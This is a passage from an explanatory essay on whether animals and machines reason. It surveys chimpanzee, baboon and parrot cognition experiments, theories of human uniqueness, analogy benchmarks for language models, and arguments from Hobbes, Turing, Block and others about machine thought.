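The chimpanzees took the partner of the empty cup in 48% of trials, but took the same cup in only 29% when the four cups formed a single group and there were no pairs to reason about, so they were not choosing at random. But an animal that had worked out where the food must be should have done far better than 48%.

Leahy and Carey's idea that animals treat guesses as facts would explain scores near 50%. They argue that animals and very young children lack the concepts of possibility and necessity, which people acquire with language. In the four-cup task, such an animal makes one guess for each piece of food. If one guess turns out wrong, the animal moves that guess to the other cup in the pair. It now believes that two cups contain food, although only one is certain to, and picks either. If the experimenter removes the food from one pair, the animal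 believes the only food left is in the other pair, so it goes there.

This fits the chimpanzees' scores quite well, but so do other explanations. The chimpanzees may have remembered only that there was food on the left and food on the right. They may also have changed their estimates of how likely each cup was to contain food without regarding any cup as certain, although it is unclear why that would produce scores so close to 50%. Or the task may have overloaded their memory. To test this, Engelmann and colleagues left the empty cup open as a reminder for eight chimpanzees, who again chose its partner in 48% of trials. The researchers concluded that Chrysippus was probably right about animals.

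An older result is hard to reconcile with the idea that chimpanzees treat guesses as facts. Daniel Hanus and Call found that chimpanzees prefer a single cup that contains food to a set of six cups, only one of which does. A chimpanzee that treated its guess about which of the six cups held food as a fact should have no preference.

Olive baboons did better in one respect. Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues let them search the four cups themselves by choosing one cup and then another. After finding an empty cup, three of the four baboons that passed the preliminary tests stayed with the same pair more often than random choice would predict, and two of these did so more than 50% of the time. But after finding food, the three did not reliably move to the other pair.

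Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw (2021), in *Do Monkeys and Young Children Understand Exclusive “Or” Relations?*, object that the baboons had not understood that the food in each pair was in one cup or the other but not both. They found the same pattern in children from two and a half to four years old. The disjunctive syllogism is valid without the "not both", but the failure still matters because it suggests a simpler explanation. A baboon that just kept searching near the last cup would pass when that cup was empty and fail when it contained food.

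The best individual performance on these tasks comes from Griffin, a grey parrot. Pepperberg and colleagues report that he passed both the three-cup and four-cup tasks and outperformed five-year-old children. Controls ruled out a learned habit of choosing the cup next to the empty one. Griffin could name objects and colours in English but knew no words for "or" or "not", so an animal can pass without such words. In earlier tests, his memory for hidden objects had been nearly as good as human adults', which may explain why he did better than apes or small children. He is only one bird, though, and had taken part in experiments almost all his life. Pepperberg and colleagues also accept that an animal could pass by adjusting probabilities, without any concept of "or".

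### Betting on a guess

Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, tested more directly whether chimpanzees treat guesses as facts. They hid a whole grape under one of two cups and let a chimpanzee choose. Before revealing what was under its cup, they replaced the other cup with half a grape and let the chimpanzee choose again. A chimpanzee that is sure of its first choice should keep it, while one that realises it may be wrong has a reason to take the half grape.

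Nine chimpanzees took the half grape in about 11% of trials when they had watched the experimenter hide a whole grape, and in 53% when a screen had blocked their view. The screen itself might have made them cautious, so Jones and Call next used it in every trial and varied the number of cups behind it. Ten chimpanzees took the half grape in about 10% of trials when there was one cup, and in 37% when there were two. If they had treated their guesses as facts, they would have been as sure with two cups as with one.

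Jones and Call then let the chimpanzees see inside the cup they had not chosen before offering them the half grape. If that cup was empty, the whole grape had to be under the chosen one. In a first attempt with eight chimpanzees, whether the other cup was empty made no reliable difference overall to how often they took the half grape. In an improved version, where the half grape was no longer put in the removed cup's place, nine chimpanzees took it in 13% of trials when the other cup was empty and in 71% when that cup had contained the whole grape.

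Learning about one cup therefore changed how much the chimpanzees would bet on the other, which should not happen if they were thinking "maybe A, maybe B". Jones and Call point out that this does not establish deduction, because the chimpanzees may have thought only that the grape was now more likely to be in the other cup.

In 2025, Jones and Call also gave the four-cup task to 19 apes of four species. When the apes searched for themselves, a five-year-old orangutan came close to what logic requires. She left the first pair in 8% of trials after finding an empty cup, and in 89% after finding food. But she could have done this by following a rule such as "move after a success, stay after a failure".

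To check, Jones and Call mixed in trials with both pieces of food in the same pair, where the rule leads to mistakes. The orangutan made some of those mistakes. In this second experiment, the 15 apes' choices on the ordinary trials no longer depended reliably on what the first cup had contained. The apes may never have made the inference, or they may have been unable to keep track of the changing arrangement. Jones and Call lean towards the second explanation because both groups of apes had passed the two-cup betting task.

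### Changing one's mind for a reason

Cup tasks test whether an animal recognises certainty, but most evidence only makes a conclusion more or less likely. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) studied how chimpanzees respond to conflicting evidence. They ran five experiments at the Ugandan sanctuary, with 15 to 23 chimpanzees in each, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

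In the first two experiments, the researchers hid food in one of two boxes. A chimpanzee received a clue that favoured one box and chose, then received a clue that favoured the other and chose again. In the first experiment, according to Nautilus, the strong clue was seeing the food and the weak clue was hearing it rattle. Chimpanzees tended to switch boxes when the strong clue came second, but to keep their choice when it came first. An animal that followed the latest clue would have switched in both cases. Smithsonian magazine's *Chimpanzees Weigh Evidence to Make a Smart Choice* reports that the researchers concluded that chimpanzees rank sight above sound, and sound above traces of food.

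In the third experiment, according to ScienceAlert, the researchers gave the chimpanzees a strong clue for one box, a weak clue for another, and no clue for a third. They then took away the box with the strong clue, and most of the chimpanzees chose the box with the weak clue over the one with no clue. These chimpanzees had remembered the weak evidence and still used it after receiving stronger evidence for another box.

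The fourth experiment compared repeated clues with new ones. Sometimes the researcher shook the same box again, which added no information. At other times the chimpanzees got a new clue, such as a second piece of food dropping into the box. They were significantly more likely to change their choice after a new clue. This counts against the idea that every clue simply pushes the animal towards a box, although a new clue may also attract more attention than a repeated one.

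The last experiment used what philosophers call defeaters, which are reasons to give up a belief. An overriding defeater directly contradicts the belief. *Nonverbal Rationality?*, a study of young children, dogs and pigs, gives the example of a person who believes there are apples in the cupboard, then goes back and sees none. An undermining defeater removes the reason for a belief without contradicting it. For example, someone may learn that the apples they saw through the cupboard's glass door were a picture, though there could still be apples behind it.

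The conference summary *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* describes an experiment with 22 chimpanzees. In the auditory version, a chimpanzee heard a rattle in one box and chose that box. The experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In the visual version, the chimpanzee saw food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a clear screen. The chimpanzees switched to the other box significantly more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen, and the effect was about as strong for sound as for sight.

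Reports differ on how consistently the chimpanzees chose rationally. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* reports that they almost always made the choice that a model of rational choice predicts. Nautilus reports that they made rational choices two or three times as often as the alternative, which would still leave many mistakes.

### Association or reflection?

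Learned association could explain the results of the first three experiments. Over their lives, the chimpanzees would have found food more reliably after seeing it than after hearing a rattle, so they might just go to the box with the strongest cue. In the third experiment, the weak cue was the best one left.

The defeaters are much harder to explain by association alone. The stone and the leaf were both inedible and both appeared after a rattle, but only the stone could have caused the rattle. For association to explain the difference, the chimpanzees must already have learned that a rattle followed by a stone means no food, and separately learned something similar about pictures of apples. It is simpler to suppose that they understood what had made the noise.

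Schleihauf and colleagues go further and conclude that chimpanzees reflect on their evidence. Scientific American mentions the alternative, an "unreflective responsiveness to evidence" that even an amoeba shows when it follows a chemical trail to food. The chimpanzees' behavior was far more flexible than that. But a chimpanzee can give up on the box with the stone by thinking only about stones, noises and food, without also thinking about its own reasons for believing something.

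Jan Engelmann, a co-author, told Scientific American that the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who did not take part, largely agrees but leaves open what the reflection consists of. He suggests that chimpanzees may think mainly in pictures.

Dogs, pigs and two-year-old children did not show the same selectivity in a different test. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* describes how Blakey and colleagues let them watch two people indicate where a reward was. One person was always right and the other was right half the time. When the two people later used a new signal, neither the children nor the animals distinguished between them. This task required remembering several past mistakes and drawing a general conclusion about a person, so failing it does not show that dogs or pigs would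 fail with the stone and the leaf.

### Which kinds of reasoning animals have

If reasoning means reaching a conclusion in a way that depends on the evidence for it, the experiment with the stone and the leaf is good evidence that chimpanzees reason. They gave up a conclusion when the evidence for it was undermined, and were more likely to keep it when a similar event left that evidence intact. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether they reflect on what they are doing.

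Their behavior there looks like abduction. Food is a good explanation for a rattle until a stone appears that explains it just as well. Engelmann and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which chimpanzees used the trail food had left behind to work out where it was.

There is also some evidence of induction. When Griffin knew the proportions of each kind of object in a collection, he could predict what an experimenter would draw from it about as well as six- and seven-year-old children.

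The evidence for deduction is weaker. Chimpanzees become more confident about one hiding place when they learn that another is empty, and Griffin chose as if he knew that the remaining cup must contain the food. But nobody has shown that an animal thinks a conclusion follows necessarily. We may never be able to tell from choices alone, because an animal that thinks a cup is 99% likely to contain food will choose it just as readily as one that is certain.

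Many species also pass tests of transitive inference, as in "Ann is taller than Beth, and Beth is taller than Carol, so Ann is taller than Carol". Huber describes how experimenters trained squirrel monkeys on pairs of items, rewarding them for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. They then offered B and D together for the first time. Each had earned a reward in one pairing and not in another, yet the monkeys almost always chose B. Rats, pigeons and chicks have passed similar tests. But this may not be reasoning. B had appeared alongside A, which always brought a reward, and some of A's attraction may have passed to B.

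These experiments are a problem for Descartes's language test, because chimpanzees respond to reasons without being able to discuss them. His test of breadth is harder to answer, because most of the experiments involved finding food in containers, and when Jones and Call varied the arrangement from trial to trial, even the orangutan that had done so well began to make mistakes.

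## What can human reasoning do that animal reasoning cannot?

Chimpanzees respond to evidence, but only humans navigate by maps, diagnose each other's illnesses and explain the world by causes they can't see. Researchers have proposed at least four explanations for the difference, based on relations, symbols, language and culture. The explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about a machine trained on human text.

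### Roles and relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued in *Darwin's mistake* (2008) that Darwin was wrong to call the difference between human and animal minds one of degree. They accept that animals learn about relations they can perceive. In their view, only humans also reason about the roles things play in a relation, whatever those things look like, and about relations between relations. For example, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" involve the same people in different roles. Preschool children compare relations when they understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the two pairs look nothing alike.

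Many psychologists thought the relational matching task tested animals for this ability. The experimenter shows a pair of identical objects, AA, and offers a choice between BB and CD. The right answer is BB, because its two objects are also the same. If the first pair is EF, the right answer is GH, not JJ. The choices never include an object from the first pair, so looking for a familiar object doesn't help. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed with pairs, and baboons and pigeons have passed with larger sets.

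Penn and colleagues think an animal can pass the task without any concept of sameness, by judging how varied each display is and choosing the one about as varied as the sample. They cite an experiment in which two baboons and two people learned the task with 16 icons in each display. When the sample was reduced to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different, where there was much less variety to detect than among 16 different icons.

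A chimpanzee called Sarah was the best candidate for an animal that understood analogies. She seemed to grasp that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. But later tests with geometric shapes showed that she was counting how many features changed. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling. By 2008 nobody had repeated the padlock result.

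The journal printed many replies, some with counterexamples. Irene Pepperberg described Alex, a grey parrot who could look at two unfamiliar objects and say which of colour, shape or material was the same or different, or "none" if nothing was. He also said "none", without being trained to, when asked which of two equally large objects was bigger. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton described scrub-jays that moved their hidden food if another bird had watched them hide it, though only jays that had stolen food themselves did this.

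Penn and colleagues answered that judging sameness is a poor test of whether an animal understands roles, because two identical objects can swap places without changing the relation. This is a fair reply to the case of Alex, but the evidence from jays is harder to dismiss. A jay that has stolen food seems to see itself as a possible victim, though stealing may simply have taught it that food hidden in view of another bird tends to disappear.

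Other commentators complained that no experiment could refute the theory, so Penn and colleagues listed several that would. In one, an animal watches someone open a box by setting three switches to up, down, down. It then gets a box with three knobs, which opens if the animal turns them left, right, right. The two boxes look different and require different movements, so the animal can carry over only the pattern. An animal that reliably solved varied problems of this kind would show that humans are not alone in reasoning about relations by analogy.

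### Symbols and nesting

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues emphasise that people combine symbols according to rules in language, mathematics and music. These rules allow recursion, which means putting a structure inside another of the same kind, as in "Ann thinks that Ben knows that Carol left".

A symbol also has to work in both directions. The word "dog" makes people think of a dog, and seeing a dog can bring the word to mind. *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* (Van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and monkeys reverse associations without being taught to. In the first experiment, 31 people and two macaques spent three days learning four pairs of a picture and a speech sound, each presented in a fixed order. The researchers then scanned their brains while presenting some pairs in the opposite order and some mismatched.

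The humans' brains responded more strongly to mismatched pairs in both the learned order and the reverse, while the monkeys' brains did so only in the learned order. The subjects did not have to choose anything, so the monkeys can't have failed by misunderstanding what to do. Only two monkeys were tested, but van Kerkoerle and colleagues also cite a study of 20 baboons that had learned pairs of shapes to more than 80% accuracy. When the order was reversed, the baboons scored 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

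An animal that learned associations in one direction and readily reversed them would count against this part of the proposal. It would not refute the rest, because reversibility is necessary for symbols but not sufficient. Refuting the rest would require an animal that combines signs in new, nested ways to express new meanings.

Orangutan calls may have a structure related to recursion. De Gregorio, Gamba and Lameira (2025), in *Third‐order self‐embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans*, recorded the alarm calls of seven wild females in Sumatra after a person crawled past under a sheet, sometimes one with tiger stripes. The calls came in groups, which formed bouts, which in turn formed longer series. The researchers found a regular beat at each of the three levels and concluded that recursion evolved gradually.

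This is weak evidence of the kind of recursion found in language. The researchers sorted the calls into levels by the length of the silences between them, so the levels were largely bound to differ in speed, though each did not have to have a regular beat. More importantly, nesting a beat inside a slower one does not change what a call means, whereas the nesting in the sentence about Ann, Ben and Carol determines who knows what.

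### Language

Gary Lupyan, another of the 2008 commentators, accepted the gap but questioned whether evolution had built it directly into the human brain. He suggested that people might instead acquire these abilities by learning a language. Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie made a similar argument using the relational matching task. In one study, four chimpanzees trained with symbols passed the task, and a fifth without this training failed. Three-year-old children choose at random, but do much better if the experimenter labels the pairs, even with a made-up word.

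*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) describes a vocabulary as a store of abstractions that are much easier to learn than to invent. Few people could invent number words, for example, but children learn them readily, and adults without them struggle to keep track of exact quantities. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language also have difficulty with some spatial problems and with understanding what other people believe.

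Evidence from the brain seems to show that people can reason without language. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues found that the areas people use to understand sentences are not active when they work with numbers or think about other people's beliefs. Some people who have lost most of their language can still reason about beliefs and causes. Lupyan and colleagues reply that people may need language to develop an ability but not to use it later. This is plausible, but it means that studies of adults who have already learned language can't settle whether reasoning depends on it.

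Infants are a better test of whether reversing associations depends on language. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues cite a study in which four- to five-month-olds showed signs of reversing an association between a picture and a type of nonsense word. The infants could not yet speak, so this ability probably doesn't depend on having learned a vocabulary, though they had been hearing speech for months. Penn and colleagues argue that nested sentences would be useless to a creature that could not already have nested thoughts.

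It would be strong evidence against Lupyan's view if children with no language reasoned about relations as well as other children, or if an AI learned to do so without any language in its training. Lupyan and colleagues propose comparing networks trained with and without language. They expect the networks trained without it to have trouble with analogies and with understanding other people's beliefs.

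### Argument and inherited know-how

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly for social purposes. People give reasons to justify themselves and persuade others, and they judge the reasons others give. This would explain why people are often biased and lazy when defending their own views but more demanding of other people's arguments. It also fits the finding that groups that discuss Wason's card puzzle solve it much more often than individuals do. The theory would be weakened if people were just as critical of their own reasons, or if discussion did not help with problems whose answers can be shown to be correct.

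The anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts more weight on cumulative culture, in which each generation inherits techniques and improves them. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes how people in the Amazon make bitter manioc safe to eat through several days of grating, washing and cooking. They don't need to know that this removes cyanide, and no individual is likely to have worked out the whole process. On this view, humans learn from one another far better than other apes do, but are not much cleverer as individuals.

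Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy made a similar claim about a child who survived alone on a desert island. They thought this person's cognitive skills as an adult would not differ very much from those of other great apes. Nobody can run that experiment, but Henrich's account would look wrong if people cut off from any tradition regularly reinvented complex techniques. Cumulative culture would not be unique to humans if an animal tradition kept improving until no individual could have invented the result alone.

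Culture may also depend on reasoning about roles. Two of the 2008 commentators, Markman and Stilwell, gave the example of someone who cracks a nut with a rock. A person who thinks of the rock as one kind of "breaker" can look for a better one, and culture then preserves the improvement.

### Predictions about machines

Lupyan and colleagues make an explicit prediction about AI, and Penn and colleagues come close to one. The other predictions in this table are inferences from the accounts.

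| Account | Prediction about a neural network trained on human text |
|---|---|
| Roles and relations | It will fail when only roles can guide it, unless its design keeps roles separate from the things that fill them |
| Symbols and nesting | It will not reverse associations or handle nesting reliably, unless it has some equivalent of the human brain's symbol system |
| Language | It will pick up many human abstractions, and do better with relations than a network trained without language |
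| Argument and culture | It will inherit ways of arguing and know-how that people have written down, but not skills they pass on only by demonstration |

Penn and colleagues wrote that relational reasoning "does not come naturally to neural networks". They thought traditional networks could imitate much of animal cognition but would need a fundamentally different design to go further. Drew Rendall, John Vokey and Hugh Notman disagreed in the same issue of the journal. They pointed to a program that had extracted relations between word meanings from a large collection of text, using only the contexts in which words appeared. This suggested that enough association might produce everything that looks like relational thought. Language models have since provided a much larger test of this idea.

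### Analogies in language models

Keith Holyoak, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, also worked on the best-known early test. In 2023 he, Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the question is what "i j k l" becomes. Most people answer "i j k m".

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, checked whether the models had seen too many similar problems in training. They kept the rules but changed the alphabet. For example, if "u" and "b" swap places, "b" comes after "t", so "q r s t" becomes "q r s b". Across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of the simplest problems, GPT-3 solved 49% and the later GPT-4 solved 45%. People did about as well with strange alphabets as with the normal one, while the models did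 much worse. On the hardest problems, people solved only 26% and GPT-4 only 20%.

They also used grids of digits with one cell left empty, where the task is to work out what belongs in it. The models beat people on the original puzzles but did much worse when the empty cell was not in its usual place at the bottom right:

| | Original puzzles | Empty cell moved | Digits replaced by symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
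| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

In a third test, the solver had to choose which of two stories was analogous to a given story. In the 2023 data, GPT-4 was right 89% of the time when the correct story came first and 61% when it came second.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already replied to an earlier report of the alphabet results. They argued that the strange alphabets required counting along a list, which language models were known to do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used only to find the positions of letters, it did about as well as people. However, this version also wrote out its reasoning, while the version without code was told to give only the answer, so the extra steps might explain part of the improvement.

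The reply shows that GPT-4's failure with new alphabets did not come from a general inability to make analogies. A subject may fail because of some other demand of the task, as apes do when they lose track of cups. But difficulty with counting doesn't easily explain GPT-4's trouble with the empty cell, since it correctly located the cell every time Lewis and Mitchell asked. GPT-4's ability to make analogies seems to have been real, but it depended much more on the format of the problem than people's did.

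Reasoning models later did better on some tests. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports scores between 83% and 91% on analogies, higher than the same models' scores on deduction. But *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 87% accuracy on a standard set of pattern puzzles to 17% on a harder set, and DeepSeek's R1 fell from 81% to 23%. The harder puzzles were longer, used a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the pictures showed, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from difficulty with relations.

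*Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models* (Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer, 2025) reports the most direct test of relational reasoning. Most of its 13,640 problems use made-up words, as in "COR is the same as WUG and WUG is different from LOM. Is COR the same as LOM?" The analogy problems require judging whether two stated relations are the same. On these, two of OpenAI's reasoning models scored about 83% and 84%, while two of Meta's ordinary language models scored 55%, close to chance. Adults scored about 65% on the analogies in an earlier, much shorter test of a similar kind.

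Some of the models' apparent mistakes on analogies may have been reasonable answers. If A is more than B and B is more than C, both relations are "more than", but the differences could be of different sizes, so it could be reasonable to answer that the relations are not the same.

Other problems used relations such as "contains", which give the two things different roles. The larger OpenAI model got nearly all of these right, and still got 93% right when the researchers shuffled the order of the statements. These problems avoid Penn and colleagues' objection that sameness does not test roles, and their made-up words gave the model no familiar facts to rely on. Some problems were simple reversals, but the model could read the relation in the prompt, whereas the monkeys had to remember an association they had learned.

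These results count against the claim that a neural network trained mostly on text cannot reason about roles. They do not show whether Rendall and his colleagues were right that association is enough, because modern language models also use attention, a mechanism that adjusts how the network represents each word according to the words around it. Attention may be the kind of design change that Penn and colleagues had in mind. The results also fit Lupyan's account, but showing that language was necessary would require a comparison with networks trained on something else.

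### Unique among animals

Even if no other living animal can reason about roles, that doesn't mean no machine can. Humans are also the only animals that do long division, but pocket calculators do it too.

Penn and colleagues point out that if every organism that had ever lived were still alive, there would be no gap between humans and other animals. The gap exists partly because the species in between died out, and those extinctions don't affect what a computer can do. To conclude that machines cannot reason as humans do, someone would have to identify what gives humans that ability and show that a machine could not have it.

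None of the four accounts does this. Penn and colleagues even say that humans are special in how closely we approximate a "physical symbol system", an idea from early AI research, and they use a computer model to show how a brain might approximate one.

A machine that passes a test no chimpanzee can pass does not necessarily have the chimpanzee's abilities. Webb and colleagues note that there is no particular reason to expect abilities that go together in people to go together in machines, which develop very differently.

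## Can reasoning be carried out by a machine, or only imitated?

The comparison with other animals does not rule out a machine that reasons. The argument that such a machine is possible is older than computers and starts from the idea that reasoning is a kind of calculation.

### Reasoning as calculation

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that reason is "nothing but reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting. He later gave the example of someone who sees something in the distance and can tell only that it is a body. When it comes closer he sees that it moves by itself, and when it speaks he realises that it is rational. Adding these ideas together gives him the idea of a man.

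Hobbes did not explain how to turn arguments into sums. Later logicians did, using the fact that whether a deduction is valid depends only on its form. Let A stand for "The food is in the first cup" and B for "The food is in the second cup". The premises of the two-cup inference are then "A or B" and "not A". Each sentence is either true or false, which gives four cases:

| A | B | A or B | Not A | Are both premises true? |
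|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | False | No |
| True | False | True | False | No |
| False | True | True | True | Yes |
| False | False | False | True | No |

Both premises are true in only one case, and B is true in that case, so B follows from them. A machine can fill in this table by comparing marks, with no information about cups or food. If the first cup turns out to contain food, the second premise becomes "A" instead of "not A". Both premises are then true in two cases, and B is true in only one of them, so the machine draws no conclusion about B.

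A machine built to follow this table could do nothing else, but in 1936 Alan Turing described one that could follow any set of rules. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) compares a digital computer to a clerk who calculates on paper, following a book of rules with no authority to depart from it. The computer stores its rules as numbers in the same memory as its data. For example, 6809430217 might mean "add the number in position 6809 to the one in position 4302 and put the result back in position 4302", where the final 17 is the code for that operation. Other instructions make the next step depend on an earlier result.

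You can give a digital computer a different job by changing the numbers in its memory, without changing its hardware. With enough time and memory, it can imitate any machine that moves in definite steps, by following a table of what that machine does in each state. Turing therefore called digital computers universal machines.

Turing and Alonzo Church independently proposed the Church–Turing thesis, which states that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a mechanical procedure, given unlimited time and paper. Nobody can prove this, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea, but very different attempts to define it precisely have all covered the same calculations. The thesis applies only to procedures that a person could carry out by rote, though people often cite it as if it meant that a computer can do whatever a mind or a physical object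 can do.

In 1976, the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the bolder claim that being a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. A physical symbol system is a machine containing physical patterns that can stand for things, along with processes that build, copy and change structures made of those patterns. If they were right, anything intelligent, including a person, would be a symbol system, and someone could organise any large enough symbol system to act intelligently. They offered this as a hypothesis to test, and had some evidence for it. Twenty years earlier, their program Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics.

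Language models have made it less certain that reasoning requires symbols. Kempt and Lavie point out that many philosophers thought human-level reasoning required a grasp of symbols and how they relate, but reasoning models learned to solve problems by imitating and refining text. Kempt and Lavie consider it an open question whether the networks manipulate something like symbols internally.

Someone could accept all this and still deny that a machine has beliefs or makes inferences. Functionalists answer that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, whether neurons or transistors play it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains. For example, the belief that the first cup is empty is the state that usually results from looking into an empty cup and that, together with the belief that one cup has food, leads to reaching for the other.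 The philosopher Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes Hilary Putnam's early version, which identified mental states with the states of a Turing machine. On the functionalist view, a program whose states play the right roles makes the inference.

This makes a good case for deduction, but nobody has written a rule book for everything people do when they reason, and Turing agreed that nobody could. For example, a rule to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one doesn't cover what to do if both come on together. Turing distinguished such "rules of conduct", which people can consciously follow, from "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature that govern a human body. A person may obey laws of behaviour without having a complete set of rules of conduct.

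### Simulating a brain

If the laws of nature govern whatever happens in a brain, a machine might reproduce human reasoning by simulating those laws, even if nobody ever discovers the rules of reasoning. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, who believe AGI is impossible, set out this argument in three steps:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. It changes according to physical laws. In quantum mechanics, you find the state of an isolated system after time t by applying U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) to its starting state. H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energy of the system's parts and their interactions, ħ is a constant of nature, and i is the square root of −1.
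3. A universal quantum computer can simulate any such system as precisely as anyone likes. This is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985.

Deutsch's principle is much stronger than the Church–Turing thesis because it covers physical systems as well as procedures that a person could follow. It implies that a computer could in principle simulate a brain.

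Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that physicists have only very incomplete models of nature, which mostly suit artificial or idealised settings. This is a fair criticism of the principle, but the argument requires only that computers can approximate the processes thinking depends on, at the precision that matters for thinking. The processes neuroscientists have described, such as currents flowing through the membranes of nerve cells, follow equations that computers can solve approximately. Anyone who thinks the brain also relies on something that no computer could approximate would have to identify it. Landgrebe and Smith do not try to, and they say they are not claiming that a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable if we knew its equations.

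The next objection is that we cannot know what we would need to apply the formula to a brain, which includes the Hamiltonian and starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, plus the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody will get these, but reasoning does not seem to require an exact copy. Turing made this point about the nervous system, where a small error in the size of one impulse can make a large difference to the next. He compared it to an analogue calculating machine whose exact answer for the value of pi a digital computer could not predict. The computer could still give the right sort of answer by choosing between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two apart. In the same way, a machine could reason as well as people do without reproducing any particular person's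 thoughts.

This reply does not show that anyone can obtain even a good enough approximate model. Landgrebe and Smith mainly argue that nobody can, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past data do not capture.

Landgrebe and Smith also object that a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events, and so would not predict what happens in an open environment. But a brain cannot predict that either. They define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and say that brains have this ability. A perfect simulation that received the same signals as a brain would respond in the same way, so by their definition it would be intelligent.

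Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and accept that simulating a brain may be possible in principle, but they deny that anyone could get the models needed to do it. So the argument answers the question of principle fairly well but leaves the practical question open.

Another version of the argument does not depend on what happens inside the brain. Mathematicians have proved that a neural network with a single layer between its input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy, if the layer is large enough. If reasoning is a function from what people perceive to what they do, some network could match it. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorem does not show that training would ever find that network, and that it applies only to a fixed function, which human behaviour may not be. Even if someone found the network, critics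 could object that it only imitated reasoning.

### The imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He predicted in 1950 that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

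Typing hides the players' bodies and voices but lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator requests a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer, given after about 30 seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing later says that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal what it was.

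The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this standard would leave each of us unable to know that anyone else thinks, and that we get round the problem by politely assuming that everyone does. He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its own sonnet, which compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep this up. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, agrees that in practice we all use some form of Turing's test on each other, because we cannot be another person to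 check whether they think.

Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) notes that language models have passed the test by many measures and that ChatGPT can easily write a sonnet, but maintains that something is missing.

One problem with the test is that people are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed that everybody had laughed at them, the program might ask who in particular they were thinking of. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

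### The giant lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block avoids the problem of a gullible judge by requiring that a machine be able to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. He then describes a machine that meets this stricter standard without thinking.

Two people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Imagine that a huge team of programmers lists every one in which the second party always responds sensibly, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one and types its next line. After the person replies, it picks from the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

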